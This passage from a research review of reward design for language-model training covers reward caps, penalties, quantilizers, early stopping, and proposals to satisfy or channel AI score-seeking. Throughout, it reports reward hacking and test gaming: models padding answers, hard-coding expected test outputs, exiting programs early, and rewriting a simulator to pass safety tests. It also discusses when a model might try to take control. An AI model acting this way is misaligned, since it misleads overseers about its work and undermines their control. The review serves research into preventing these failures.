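The 0.1% win rate came from training well past the point where the score stopped tracking quality. A designer who tested intermediate versions could have stopped earlier, and Fu and colleagues concede that PAR does little for the best version from each run. Its main benefit is that the choice of when to stop matters less. During a second epoch of training, the min–max model's win rate fell, while PAR's stayed high.

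They also tried PAR on four base models, with another dataset and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, raw scores led to reward hacking in the two Gemma models and Llama3.1-8B, and the larger Gemma's win rate fell to zero. PAR prevented these failures. But on Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores caused no collapse and PAR had no clear advantage. Two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons from a PAR run and agreed with GPT-5-nano about 75% of the time.

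The effect was smaller under GRPO. With Llama, the win rate under raw scores fell from about 68% to 52%, while PAR finished at about 62%. With Qwen, raw scores finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% against 81%. DPO, which learns directly from pairs of answers without a separate reward, reached about 74% with Llama, higher than both PAR and raw scores.

Fu and colleagues think PAR helps mainly by keeping PPO's critic stable, and GRPO has no critic. GRPO's division by σ offers a second explanation. Suppose four answers score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. Their PAR rewards all lie between 0.993 and 1, but dividing by σ turns them into advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91, so training still pushes the policy strongly to raise scores that are already extreme. A hard cap below 5 would give all four answers the same reward and therefore zero advantage.

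### Why a fixed ceiling helped and a moving range did not

Fu and colleagues also tried hard caps, including one at 5, and found that lowering the cap reduced reward hacking. The formulas suggest why the moving range failed, but no experiment isolated the cause.

Suppose rewards are clipped to within one standard deviation of the recent average score. If recent scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the range runs from 1 to 3. The policy then finds a phrase that raises its scores, and after some training they average 5, so the range runs from 4 to 6. A hack that scores 6 would have earned 3 before and now earns 6, while an honest answer that scores 3 earns 4. Beating the recent average always brings more reward, so the policy always has an incentive to push the score up. With a fixed ceiling of 5, a score of 6 earns no more than a score of 5, while the KL penalty still grows with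 further drift. PAR also has a fixed reference, because the starting model's answers don't change.

Min–max fits this explanation less well, since its range also grows with the policy's scores. It may have worked for one epoch because it shrinks the reward. If the scores so far run from −8 to 8, each extra point adds only 1/16 to the reward. With the KL coefficient unchanged, this has the same effect as making the KL penalty 16 times as strong.

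PAR shrinks the reward as well as capping it. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so PAR makes the KL penalty at least four times as strong relative to the score. The main comparison used a weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005. In separate runs without a cap, Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Some of PAR's lead may therefore come from slower drift away from the reference model rather than from the cap. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would separate the two effects.

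Centring the scores mattered too. A sigmoid applied to the raw score did much worse than PAR did with a single reference answer. The level of the raw scores on a prompt is arbitrary, so without a reference the policy may be on a nearly flat part of the curve before it has learned anything. Fu and colleagues also tried a curve that rises slowly at first and then levels off abruptly. With that curve, the policy learned less at first and still hacked the reward later.

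### When a KL penalty fails without a cap

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the score. They treat the score as true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL penalty while its true value stays about the same.

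The policy does this by very occasionally producing an enormous error. Suppose the starting model's outputs contain an error above t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e^(−t) (a light tail). If the policy raises that probability to 10/t, its average score rises by about 10 or more.

| Error size (t) | Share of outputs | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
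| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, larger errors incur a smaller penalty because the policy needs them less often, and their greater rarity in the starting model doesn't fully offset this. With a light tail, the penalty stays near 10 whatever the size of the error.

If the designer caps each reward at 20, an error of 1,000,000 adds no more than 20. To gain 10 on average, the policy has to get the full 20 in about half its outputs. Under the heavy tail, one output in 8,000 from the starting model has an error of at least 20, and raising that share to a half requires a KL divergence of about 3.8 nats. Larger errors don't reduce the divergence required. More generally, Kwa and colleagues conclude that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure.

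The designer has to cap each output's reward before averaging. If only the average is capped, the policy can reach the limit with a few huge reward errors. After that, it can improve the objective only by reducing the KL penalty, which it does best through even rarer and larger errors.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13. Heavy tails may be a greater risk where the score is a raw measurement with no natural limit, such as profit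 or the speed-up of a GPU program.

If errors in the score are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. But if large errors go with low quality, as they do in padded answers, optimization can make the policy worse even when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this explains why other researchers have seen policies deteriorate even though reward models appear light-tailed.

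### Cap each score before adding them

When a designer adds several scores, one very high score can make up for a bad one. Suppose one answer scores 10 on helpfulness and −3 on harmlessness, and another scores 2 on both. The totals are 7 and 4, so the harmful answer wins. A cap of 4 on the total makes them tie. If the designer instead caps each score at 3 before adding, the totals are 0 and 4, and the balanced answer wins.

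The 2024 paper on transforming rewards by Wang and colleagues derives a smooth version of this. It calls an answer good if a judge would prefer it to a reference answer, and uses the log-sigmoid as the reward:

R = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

The sigmoid gives the probability that an output is good. The reward R is the logarithm of this probability, so with β = 1, the KL-penalty formula multiplies each output's reference probability by e^R, the probability that the output is good.

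For several qualities, the designer adds the logarithms, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements are independent, the product is the probability that the answer is good on every quality. Suppose one answer has a 90% probability of beating the references on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another has 45% and 99%. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum, so training on it wouldn't favour either answer. With log-sigmoids, the probabilities of being good on both are 81% and 45%, so training raises the first answer's odds against the second by a factor of 1.8.

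PAR rewards could also be added, but their lower limit reduces the penalty for failure. An answer with probabilities of 99% and 1% would earn a total of 1.0, the same as one with 50% on both. The log-sigmoid gives the second answer a much higher score, because the logarithm of a probability close to zero is very negative.

Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid by training a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. They repeated the training with different KL penalties and compared log-sigmoid rewards with raw ones at similar KL divergence. The log-sigmoid did better throughout, on each quality alone and on both combined, so slower drift from the starting model can't explain its advantage. Models trained with it also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

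Of the method's two parts, centring alone changed nothing and the log-sigmoid alone made results worse. The reference also determines how much each quality counts. If the reference for harmlessness is low, that reward levels off early and training then concentrates on helpfulness.

In Fu and colleagues' comparison, the log-sigmoid scored 23 points below PAR. One likely reason is that they used the same weak KL penalty for every method. The log-sigmoid's slope is 0.5 at the reference, twice PAR's, and rises towards 1 below it. Their reference was also high, at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, so the curve flattened late.

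### Set a target for each score

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) set a separate limit on each of two scores in the training objective. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of a dialogue. One score measured how closely the wording matched a reference line, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used a separate average of text-quality and diversity measures as a proxy for the true goal.

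As training raised either score, true quality rose until a turning point, called the proxy point, and then fell. The best pair of values for the two scores together differed from the two separate proxy points.

Their most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding both scores at their proxy points. Each score has a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The weight rises when the average score is below its proxy point and falls when it is above, and it can become negative. A negative weight rewards the policy for lowering the score, whereas a ceiling only stops rewarding further increases.

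This target method and a variant that treated the proxy points as minimums both beat ordinary PPO. A third method, which maximised the scores but kept them below the proxy points, did worse, probably because its training was less stable. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, so the proxy points have to be accurate, and finding them took ten training runs and repeated access to the true measure. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for the targets during a single run.

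For a single reward model, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method more cautiously, estimating the proxy point several times and using the lowest-risk value. A constraint of this kind can also be a minimum, as in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), where the policy must reach a set level on each secondary objective.

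A target for the average score has the weakness that Kwa and colleagues describe. If scoring errors have a heavy tail, a model can reach the target with the least change from the starting model by producing a few outputs with enormous scoring errors. A designer can prevent this by also capping each output's score.

### Penalise the hack and leave the score alone

A cap treats all high scores alike, including those the policy earned without hacking. Recent methods are designed to reduce only the part of the score that comes from hacking.

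*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that has already learned to hack its reward. The method compares the model's answers with those it gave before training and fits a new reward function that explains the difference. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into simpler features, is then used to divide this reward into contributions from each feature. Features that contribute an unusually large amount on known examples of hacking form the hacking part of the reward, and the rest form the clean part.

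The designer can retrain the model on the clean part alone, subtract a multiple of the hacking part, or cap the hacking part's average. The cap is typically 10% to 20% of the original level, and a penalty rises whenever the average exceeds it. The clean part has no cap, so a good answer can still receive a higher reward. In the paper's tests, the features identified hacked outputs with more than 90% precision, and the repaired models' capabilities stayed within 3% of the original. But the method needs examples of each kind of hacking, so it can't target a kind that nobody has noticed.

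Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for new hacks while training is under way. Their method, Dynalize, uses the reward

R = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 outputs with their scores and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to score highly. It can then add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every output against the list, and a penalty is removed when sampled outputs no longer trigger it.

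They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling and story writing. They measured quality with benchmarks that were not part of the reward, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
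| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalties lowered the reward model's score and raised quality. They also improved the best result in each run, which PAR barely did. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One "Okay" is harmless, so a person reading a single reply would probably miss the problem. Retraining the reward model on the habits Dynalize had found did not prevent hacking either, and adding penalties still gave better results.

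A penalty works only if it is larger than the reward gained from the hack. If a phrase adds 2 to the reward model's score, a penalty of 0.5 still leaves a gain of 1.5. Baldo and colleagues didn't cap the reward model's score. A cap would make the penalty easier to set, though the combination still needs testing. PAR rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty of 1 would cancel the largest possible gain from any hack that the judge detects.

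### What a cap costs

A policy learns nothing from quality differences above a hard ceiling. If most outputs reach it, many GRPO groups have tied rewards and give no signal, as with a fixed bar that is too easy. Penalties for length or KL divergence then determine which of those outputs the policy favours, so it drifts towards the easiest way of reaching the ceiling. A smooth curve avoids exact ties, but the reward differences near the top can be smaller than the noise in the score.

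Clipping Atari rewards, described earlier, was an early cap that changed the task, because it left the agent in Ms. Pac-Man with no reason to hunt ghosts. Kwa and colleagues mention Atari clipping as a case where changing the reward scale may do no harm, but the Ms. Pac-Man result suggests that this depends on the game. They are more cautious about trading, where a few huge gains and losses can decide the result and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to consider their size.

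A cap also does nothing about hacks that score below it. If honest work scores 1 and a hack reliably scores 1.5, a cap of 2 leaves the hack ahead. Lowering the cap to 1 only makes them tie, and it removes the extra reward for honest work that would score more than 1. Many of the habits that Dynalize found are probably of this kind, since each may add only a little to the score.

### Where to put the cap

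The cap should be near the point where higher scores no longer reliably indicate better work. Fu and colleagues found that their reward model's estimate of a response's chance of beating the reference answer matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements fairly well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference's. Higher estimates were unreliable. Above that point, PAR's reward grows more slowly but can still rise by up to 0.2. A designer who doesn't trust any scores in that range could cap the reward at 0.8.

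A designer can look for this point by sampling outputs from the starting model and from a short training run, sorting them by score, and asking people to compare outputs from neighbouring score bands without seeing the scores. The cap belongs where people stop preferring the higher band. This takes far fewer judgements than checking the true goal throughout training. However, the point may move as the policy's behaviour changes, so the designer should repeat the comparison later in the run.

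Logging the share of outputs that reach the cap is also useful. If almost none do, the cap has little effect on training except to limit a rare extreme score. If most reach it early in training, either the cap is too low or the policy has found a hack, and reading a few of those outputs should show which.

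## Decide whether to aim for good enough

Fixed thresholds and caps limit how much reward a system can earn, and some safety researchers hope they also limit how far it will go to earn it. A delivery agent rewarded for every parcel, without limit, always has a reason to look for more vans, more drivers and eventually more drastic methods. An agent that needs to deliver only 100 parcels can do so by ordinary means and stop. Choosing an option that is good enough, instead of the best available, is called satisficing.

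### A modest target can still justify extreme steps

An agent that maximises its average reward keeps trying to raise its chance of success even when success is already likely. If its reward is 1 for delivering 100 parcels and 0 otherwise, its average reward equals its probability of success. Suppose ordinary work succeeds with probability 0.999, and commandeering all the other vans in the city raises this to 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009, but the reward includes no penalty for taking the vans, so a maximiser takes them. A penalty of 0.001 would reverse the choice, but the designer would have to think of this method in advance and be able to detect it.

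A true satisficer accepts any plan whose average reward exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, it has no reason to prefer or avoid taking the vans, because both plans qualify. *New paper* (2015), a research summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do the job, since maximising is a very effective way to clear a threshold.

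This argument applies to an agent that plans towards its reward while it acts. Training creates weaker pressure towards the extreme step. If a policy already passes a task 99.9% of the time, about 99% of groups of eight attempts contain only passes and give GRPO no signal. A policy trained on pass-or-fail rewards may therefore never learn the extreme step. It might still learn to plan for success at any cost, and the pass threshold alone doesn't prevent that.

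### Draw from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, favors high-scoring plans from a range the designer considers normal. The designer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as what a person would do in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks these actions by score and draws at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. If q is 0.01, it draws from the best 1%.

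The method comes with a guarantee about harms that the score doesn't measure. Write p(y) for the trusted probability of action y, and h(y) for its harm, which must never be negative. The actions in the top fraction have a total trusted probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q, and every other action gets a probability of 0. No action's probability can therefore exceed p(y) ÷ q, so

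average harm ≤ the sum over all actions of (p(y) ÷ q) × h(y) = (trusted distribution's average harm) ÷ q

With q at 0.01, the quantilizer does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the trusted distribution. If trusted actions cause $10 of damage on average, the quantilizer's actions cause at most $1,000 on average. If one trusted action in a billion is a disaster that scores highest, a maximiser chooses it every time, while the quantilizer chooses it at most once in ten million decisions on average. According to MIRI, Taylor also proves that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep harm low in this sense.

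The proof leaves several problems open:

- **The trusted distribution may already contain the hack.** If 1% of a model's outputs are hacks and they all score highest, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 hacks every time. The bound permits this, since 100 times 1% is 100%.
- **Repeated choices multiply the risk.** Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual steps in a row. Quantilizing each step separately can make every step 100 times as likely, which makes the whole sequence up to 10^20 times as likely. Quantilizing once over complete plans keeps the factor at 100. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that quantilizers handle badly.
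- **Benefits can hide harm in the average.** If half of the trusted actions do 100 units of unmeasured good and half do 100 units of harm, the average is zero. The top-scoring actions could still all be harmful ones. This is why the proof doesn't allow negative harm.
- **Delegation may be ordinary.** MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid building a maximiser if the trusted distribution treats doing so as bizarre. Programmers write optimisation software all the time, so a coding agent gets less protection from this.

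The quantilizer also misses most of what a stronger search could find. It will almost never use a method that comes up once in a trillion attempts drawn from the trusted distribution, even if that method would cure a disease.

### How close ordinary training comes to a quantilizer

How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Sampling gives a similar guarantee without training. If a designer draws 100 outputs from a trusted model and keeps the best, the chance of keeping a given output is at most 100 times its original probability, because it must be among the 100 drawn. The bound on harm is therefore again a factor of 100.

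In theory, a fixed bar with a KL penalty also approximates a quantilizer. Under the KL-penalty formula, all passing outputs become more likely by the same factor. If 20% of the reference model's outputs pass, that factor can't exceed 5, because their total probability can't exceed 100%. As β shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy approaches the reference model restricted to its passing outputs, which is a quantilizer with q = 0.2. If the reference model passes a task only once in a thousand attempts, the factor can reach 1,000.

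The penalty provides the guarantee. With only a threshold, every policy that always passes it scores equally well, including one that uses the same hack each time.

A graded reward between 0 and 1 gives a looser guarantee. Under the KL-penalty formula, no output's probability can then rise by more than a factor of e^(1/β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.5. When β is 0.005, as in the main PAR comparison, the factor is e^200, which is too large to be a practical limit. QRPO's quantile rewards give a tighter limit. Their factor is about ten when β is 0.1, so the ideal policy can cause at most about ten times as much harm as the reference model.

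These bounds describe ideal policies, which a real training run may miss and GRPO doesn't aim for.

### Stop before the true reward falls

Another approach is to keep the ordinary reward and stop training early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking quality once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that increasing a proxy reward will first raise the true reward and then lower it.

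Their geometric explanation treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's average reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. A reward function is then a direction in this space, and the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90° apart. When training reaches a face, it has to move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

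Suppose the designer knows that the two rewards are at most θ degrees apart. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, the proxy rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. The true reward could lie up to θ further round, at an angle of φ + θ to the movement, and it falls if that angle exceeds 90°. The designer should therefore stop when

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × the maximum rate

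When θ is 10°, training can continue until the rate falls below 17% of its maximum. That threshold rises to 50% at 30° and 87% at 60°, so very little optimization is possible with a poor proxy.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule on small simulated problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They mixed a true reward with a second random reward to make proxies of varying accuracy. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, as expected from the theorem.

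Early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any true reward within θ of the proxy might fall, even if the actual reward would have kept rising. Losses were smaller when the proxy was accurate.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a correct upper limit on θ. If the designer sets that limit too low, the worst case is as bad as without early stopping. The claim that this is the best stopping point also assumes that proxy gains per unit of movement shrink throughout training. If they don't, the rule may stop too soon, but it still prevents the fall.

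For a language model, the states would include every partial text it might write, so nobody can compute the frequencies exactly. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating these frequencies from samples and θ from expert judgements of the true reward. In practice, designers have rougher signals, such as the point where PAR's reward levels off.

### When limited ability makes a poor proxy useful

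*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens when an agent that knows its environment maximises an imperfect proxy without limit. It considers rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent reaches them. In one example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and rewrites the simulator to make its code pass. A weak agent could not do this, and even random actions would probably do little damage, since causing a blackout takes competence.

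Their first theorem gives a minimum for how much information a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ D ÷ a

Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one whose probability of yes equals the lowest acceptable value and one whose probability of yes is close to the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal.

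Suppose the lowest acceptable value is 0.5, the figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.01, and a is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or just under 300 kilobytes, which is less than many preference datasets contain. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts because they assume that specifying a single acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of them. The inequality is proven, but the conclusion that nobody could supply enough information depends on these illustrative figures.

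It also depends on the strong assumptions that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, and that what the designer wants is independent of what the environment makes possible. A second theorem lets outcomes within known clusters share a value, but the value of one cluster still gives no information about the value of another. Real preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next.

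The more hopeful result is what they call Goldilocks' Law. An agent starts from the best policies available without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. It then maximises

λ × (average proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting policies)

where λ is the optimization pressure. This is the usual KL penalty with β equal to 1/λ. The theorem says that, however little information the proxy may contain, some proxy and some value of λ produce a better result than the starting policies do. It requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and a real chance that some of the starting policies are better than others.

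This is an existence result, so it doesn't show whether a designer's existing proxy will help, how to choose λ, or how large the gain will be. The formula does imply that when λ is small, the change in true value is approximately λ times the covariance between the proxy and the true value across the starting policies. A little pressure therefore helps if outputs with higher scores also tend to be better. Designers can test this with the same blind comparison of score bands that helps to place a cap, though it can't show how much pressure is too much.

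Marklund and colleagues would also let the agent keep learning what people want instead of fixing the proxy in advance. They leave open whether their results apply to models that developers train with early stopping and then deploy unchanged, because these models don't explicitly maximise a reward when people use them.

### Tell the model that it already has full marks

All these methods limit how strongly training or planning pushes on the score. Two proposals from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead accept that training may leave a model wanting a high score, and try to satisfy that want after deployment. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* gives some support for the premise. It reports that training on reward hacks can make a model seek reward more, and says this tendency is probably hard to remove because no reward can favour models that don't try to get it.

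Redwood Research's 2026 essay *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares the wish for a high score with hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, but a fed person can attend to other things. If a model wants its grader to give it a high score, developers can grant that with almost no resources. They would promise the model a score close to the maximum on every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and could add a small bonus for good work.

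If a model is guaranteed a score of 1 whatever it does, no extreme step can raise that score. This would answer the objection that a model might take extreme steps to raise a probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, but only if the model assigns the guarantee a probability of 1. If it assigns slightly less, it could still try to secure its score.

To show how much trust matters, Redwood Research supposes that a model values the guaranteed payment as much as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. The model should then attempt to take control only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their word. At full confidence the threshold is 99%, and at 50% confidence it is just under 50%.

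The essay describes several ways this could go wrong. A satisfied model might try less hard, such as by giving up when its code fails the tests for the tenth time. Developers could train it to work harder, but it might then adapt so that the reward no longer satisfies it. Other motives may also take over. If a model is 90% driven by its score and 10% by a wish for power, satisfying its desire for score leaves it driven almost entirely by the wish for power, though it would still want to avoid getting caught and losing its reward.

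It is also hard to find out what a model wants. The essay describes two conversations in which Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice between a guaranteed charity donation and a chance of whatever cheap thing it most wanted. It reluctantly chose the donation in one conversation and denied having such preferences in both. These answers are weak evidence, because a model that wanted a high score might not admit it.

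### Give reward hacking a harmless outlet

Anders, in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, proposes preparing the model for reward hacking before reinforcement learning starts. Developers would teach the model to want a high score on the current task, and nothing beyond it. Any reward hacking during training is then meant to strengthen this desire instead of a more dangerous one, as a dam's spillway gives excess water a safe way out. After deployment, developers would tell the model that its score is guaranteed.

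For example, a model that can't pass a set of unit tests during training might exit the program early to get full marks. Once deployed, it should reason that it has full marks anyway, try to fix the program, and tell the user if it can't. For this to work, the model has to believe what developers say about its score and keep the same motives throughout deployment. It also needs good motives that survive training, because otherwise it has no reason to do useful work once it has the score it wants.

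The plan doesn't work on hacks that have become habits. A model that exits early whenever tests fail, but not to raise its score, will keep doing so even when promised full marks. Anders also worries that the preparation could make hacking start earlier and happen more often, or tie the model's skills to score-seeking so that it performs worse when there is no score to earn. A model with a single goal might also scheme better than one with scattered bad habits.

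An alternative is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable or even wanted, so a hack counts as following instructions. They remove the instruction after training. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* compares the two approaches on Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers took programming problems and introduced an error into one test for each, so that a correct program failed. The prompt showed all the tests, which let the model earn full reward by hard-coding the expected answers. They prepared the spillway model in two steps:

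1. They trained it on 5.2 million tokens of invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI with a spillway motivation, along with ordinary web text and a small amount of text about the two available hacks.
2. They trained it on 200 worked examples in which PRISM-4 has no guaranteed score, reasons about wanting one, and decides to hack.

The model was then trained with GRPO on 93 problems, using groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. The prompt described the model's want as unsatisfied throughout training. The final test used ten other problems and a prompt that described the want as satisfied.

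| Method | Hacking in the final test |
|---|---|
| Spillway, both preparation steps | about 10% |
| Spillway, without the worked examples | about 100% |
| Best general instruction to hack | about 50% |
| Instruction naming the exact hack | about 0% |

The comparison favours the spillway because the models in the last two rows had no preparation before reinforcement learning. The worked examples also used the hack that the model would later need, whereas developers usually don't know in advance which hacks a model will find. If they did, they could often detect and penalise them. Llama didn't learn to hack in this environment when the researchers trained it with a default prompt, so the preparation and prompts helped create the problem that the experiment measured.

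A simpler explanation for the 10% may be that the model learned to hack when it sees one wording and not another, without wanting anything. Commenters suggested repeating the experiment with two unrelated phrases in place of the statements about satisfaction, or changing only a few words between the training and test prompts. The researchers also note that the prepared model already hacked in about 40% of attempts before reinforcement learning, so it had less hacking left to learn and carry over into the test. Some of their 95 runs don't fit that explanation.

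The model hadn't fully acquired the intended motive either. When told it was unsatisfied, it hacked even on simple problems with correct tests, where honest work would have earned the same score. Every training problem was faulty, so the model learned nothing useful from training, and the experiment therefore couldn't test the worry about reduced effort.

### Choose a limit you can check

The quantilizer bound is the easiest of these proofs to use, because it needs only an estimate of the reference model's harm and a limit on how much more likely any output can become. Suppose serious harm occurs in one reference output in 100,000, and the designer can accept one in 1,000. Outputs can then become up to 100 times more likely, so the designer can pick the best of up to 100 samples. The reference model's harm rate is the hard part to estimate. A designer needs about 300,000 outputs with no serious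 harm to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, and the sample has to resemble the situations where the model will be used.

No comparable calculation exists for satiation. The case for it consists of an argument about models' preferences and one small experiment whose result has another plausible explanation, so a designer shouldn't accept a flawed reward in the hope of satisfying the model later.

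Aiming for good enough makes most sense when a higher score would help users little and a rare failure would harm them badly, as with an agent that manages a company's payments. In a search for new mathematical proofs, a strict limit on optimization could rule out the result the designer wants, so a reliable proof checker and an isolated machine are better protection.

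## Worked example of rewarding faster GPU code

The task is to rewrite GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's operations, so that they give the same output in less time. The raw score s is again the speed-up, the reference program's running time divided by the new program's.

The true goal is code that people can use in place of the original. Several teams have given models this task, and each has turned s into a reward differently.

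Legitimate speed-ups vary enormously, so they make an awkward raw score. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks ranging from single operations to whole networks. The model's median speed-up was 1.42, but the mean was 3.12 and the largest was 120. One task multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full one. The reference program does the full multiplication, although nearly every number in a diagonal matrix is zero. The model's program skips the zeros and runs 64 times as fast, so a designer can't treat every huge speed-up as an error.

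The score also depends on the reference code that the program is timed against. PyTorch, the library in which most of these tasks are written, normally runs operations one after another, but it has a compiler that merges them into faster code. In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter model on KernelBench's second level, which contains sequences of operations. Its programs were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch in 25.6% of attempts, compared with 1.9% when the reference was compiled PyTorch.

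### Five formulas for the same outcome

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, stack fixed bars on top of each other. Their reward is:

- −1 if the output is wrong
- 1 if it is correct
- 2 if the program also takes over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch
- 3 if it takes over 5% less time than both ordinary and compiled PyTorch

Taking 5% less time is a speed-up of about 1.05. Speed-ups above the second threshold earn no extra reward. Dai and colleagues chose a stepped reward because operations differ greatly in how much they can be sped up. A reward equal to the speed-up favours operations that are easy to speed up and gives outliers too much influence.

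*CUDA-L1* uses a cap with a moving range. It subtracts the mean speed-up from s, divides by the standard deviation, and clips the result to between −1.5 and 1.5. GRPO then normalises the clipped rewards again within each group. The limit of 1.5 is a number of standard deviations, although Li and colleagues justify it on the grounds that a speed-up of 1.5 is already a significant achievement. If speed-ups average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the limit falls at a speed-up of 3. If the algorithm keeps updating the mean and standard deviation, the limit rises with the policy's scores, like the moving range described earlier.

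The system also uses the score to choose which earlier programs to show the model, with their scores, in later prompts, and it favours high scorers. An undetected hack can therefore become an example for the model to learn from, even if the clip limits its reward.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels for AMD's chips. Their reward is 0.4 if the code compiles, another 1 if its output is correct, and a bonus for speed-ups above 1:

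bonus = the smaller of 0.375 × (log₂ s)² and 1.5

A speed-up of 1.1 adds 0.007, a speed-up of 2 adds 0.375, and the bonus reaches its cap at 4. Timing noise around 1 and small real gains therefore both earn almost nothing. Going from 2 to 4 adds three times as much as going from 1 to 2, which favours gambles at the lower end. A program that always achieves 2 earns a bonus of 0.375, while an even chance of achieving 1 or 3 earns 0.47 on average, provided the code is correct in both cases.

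*Dr. Kernel* has a hard ceiling, and its later version adds a term for coverage:

R = 1 + (the smaller of s and 3) + coverage

Coverage is the share of the program's GPU time spent in kernels that the model wrote, and an incorrect program gets 0. The coverage term discourages programs that leave nearly all the work in PyTorch. A model could raise its coverage by making its own kernel slower. Below the ceiling, this lowers the reward as long as the part left in PyTorch takes less time than the original program did, because the speed-up falls by more than the coverage rises.

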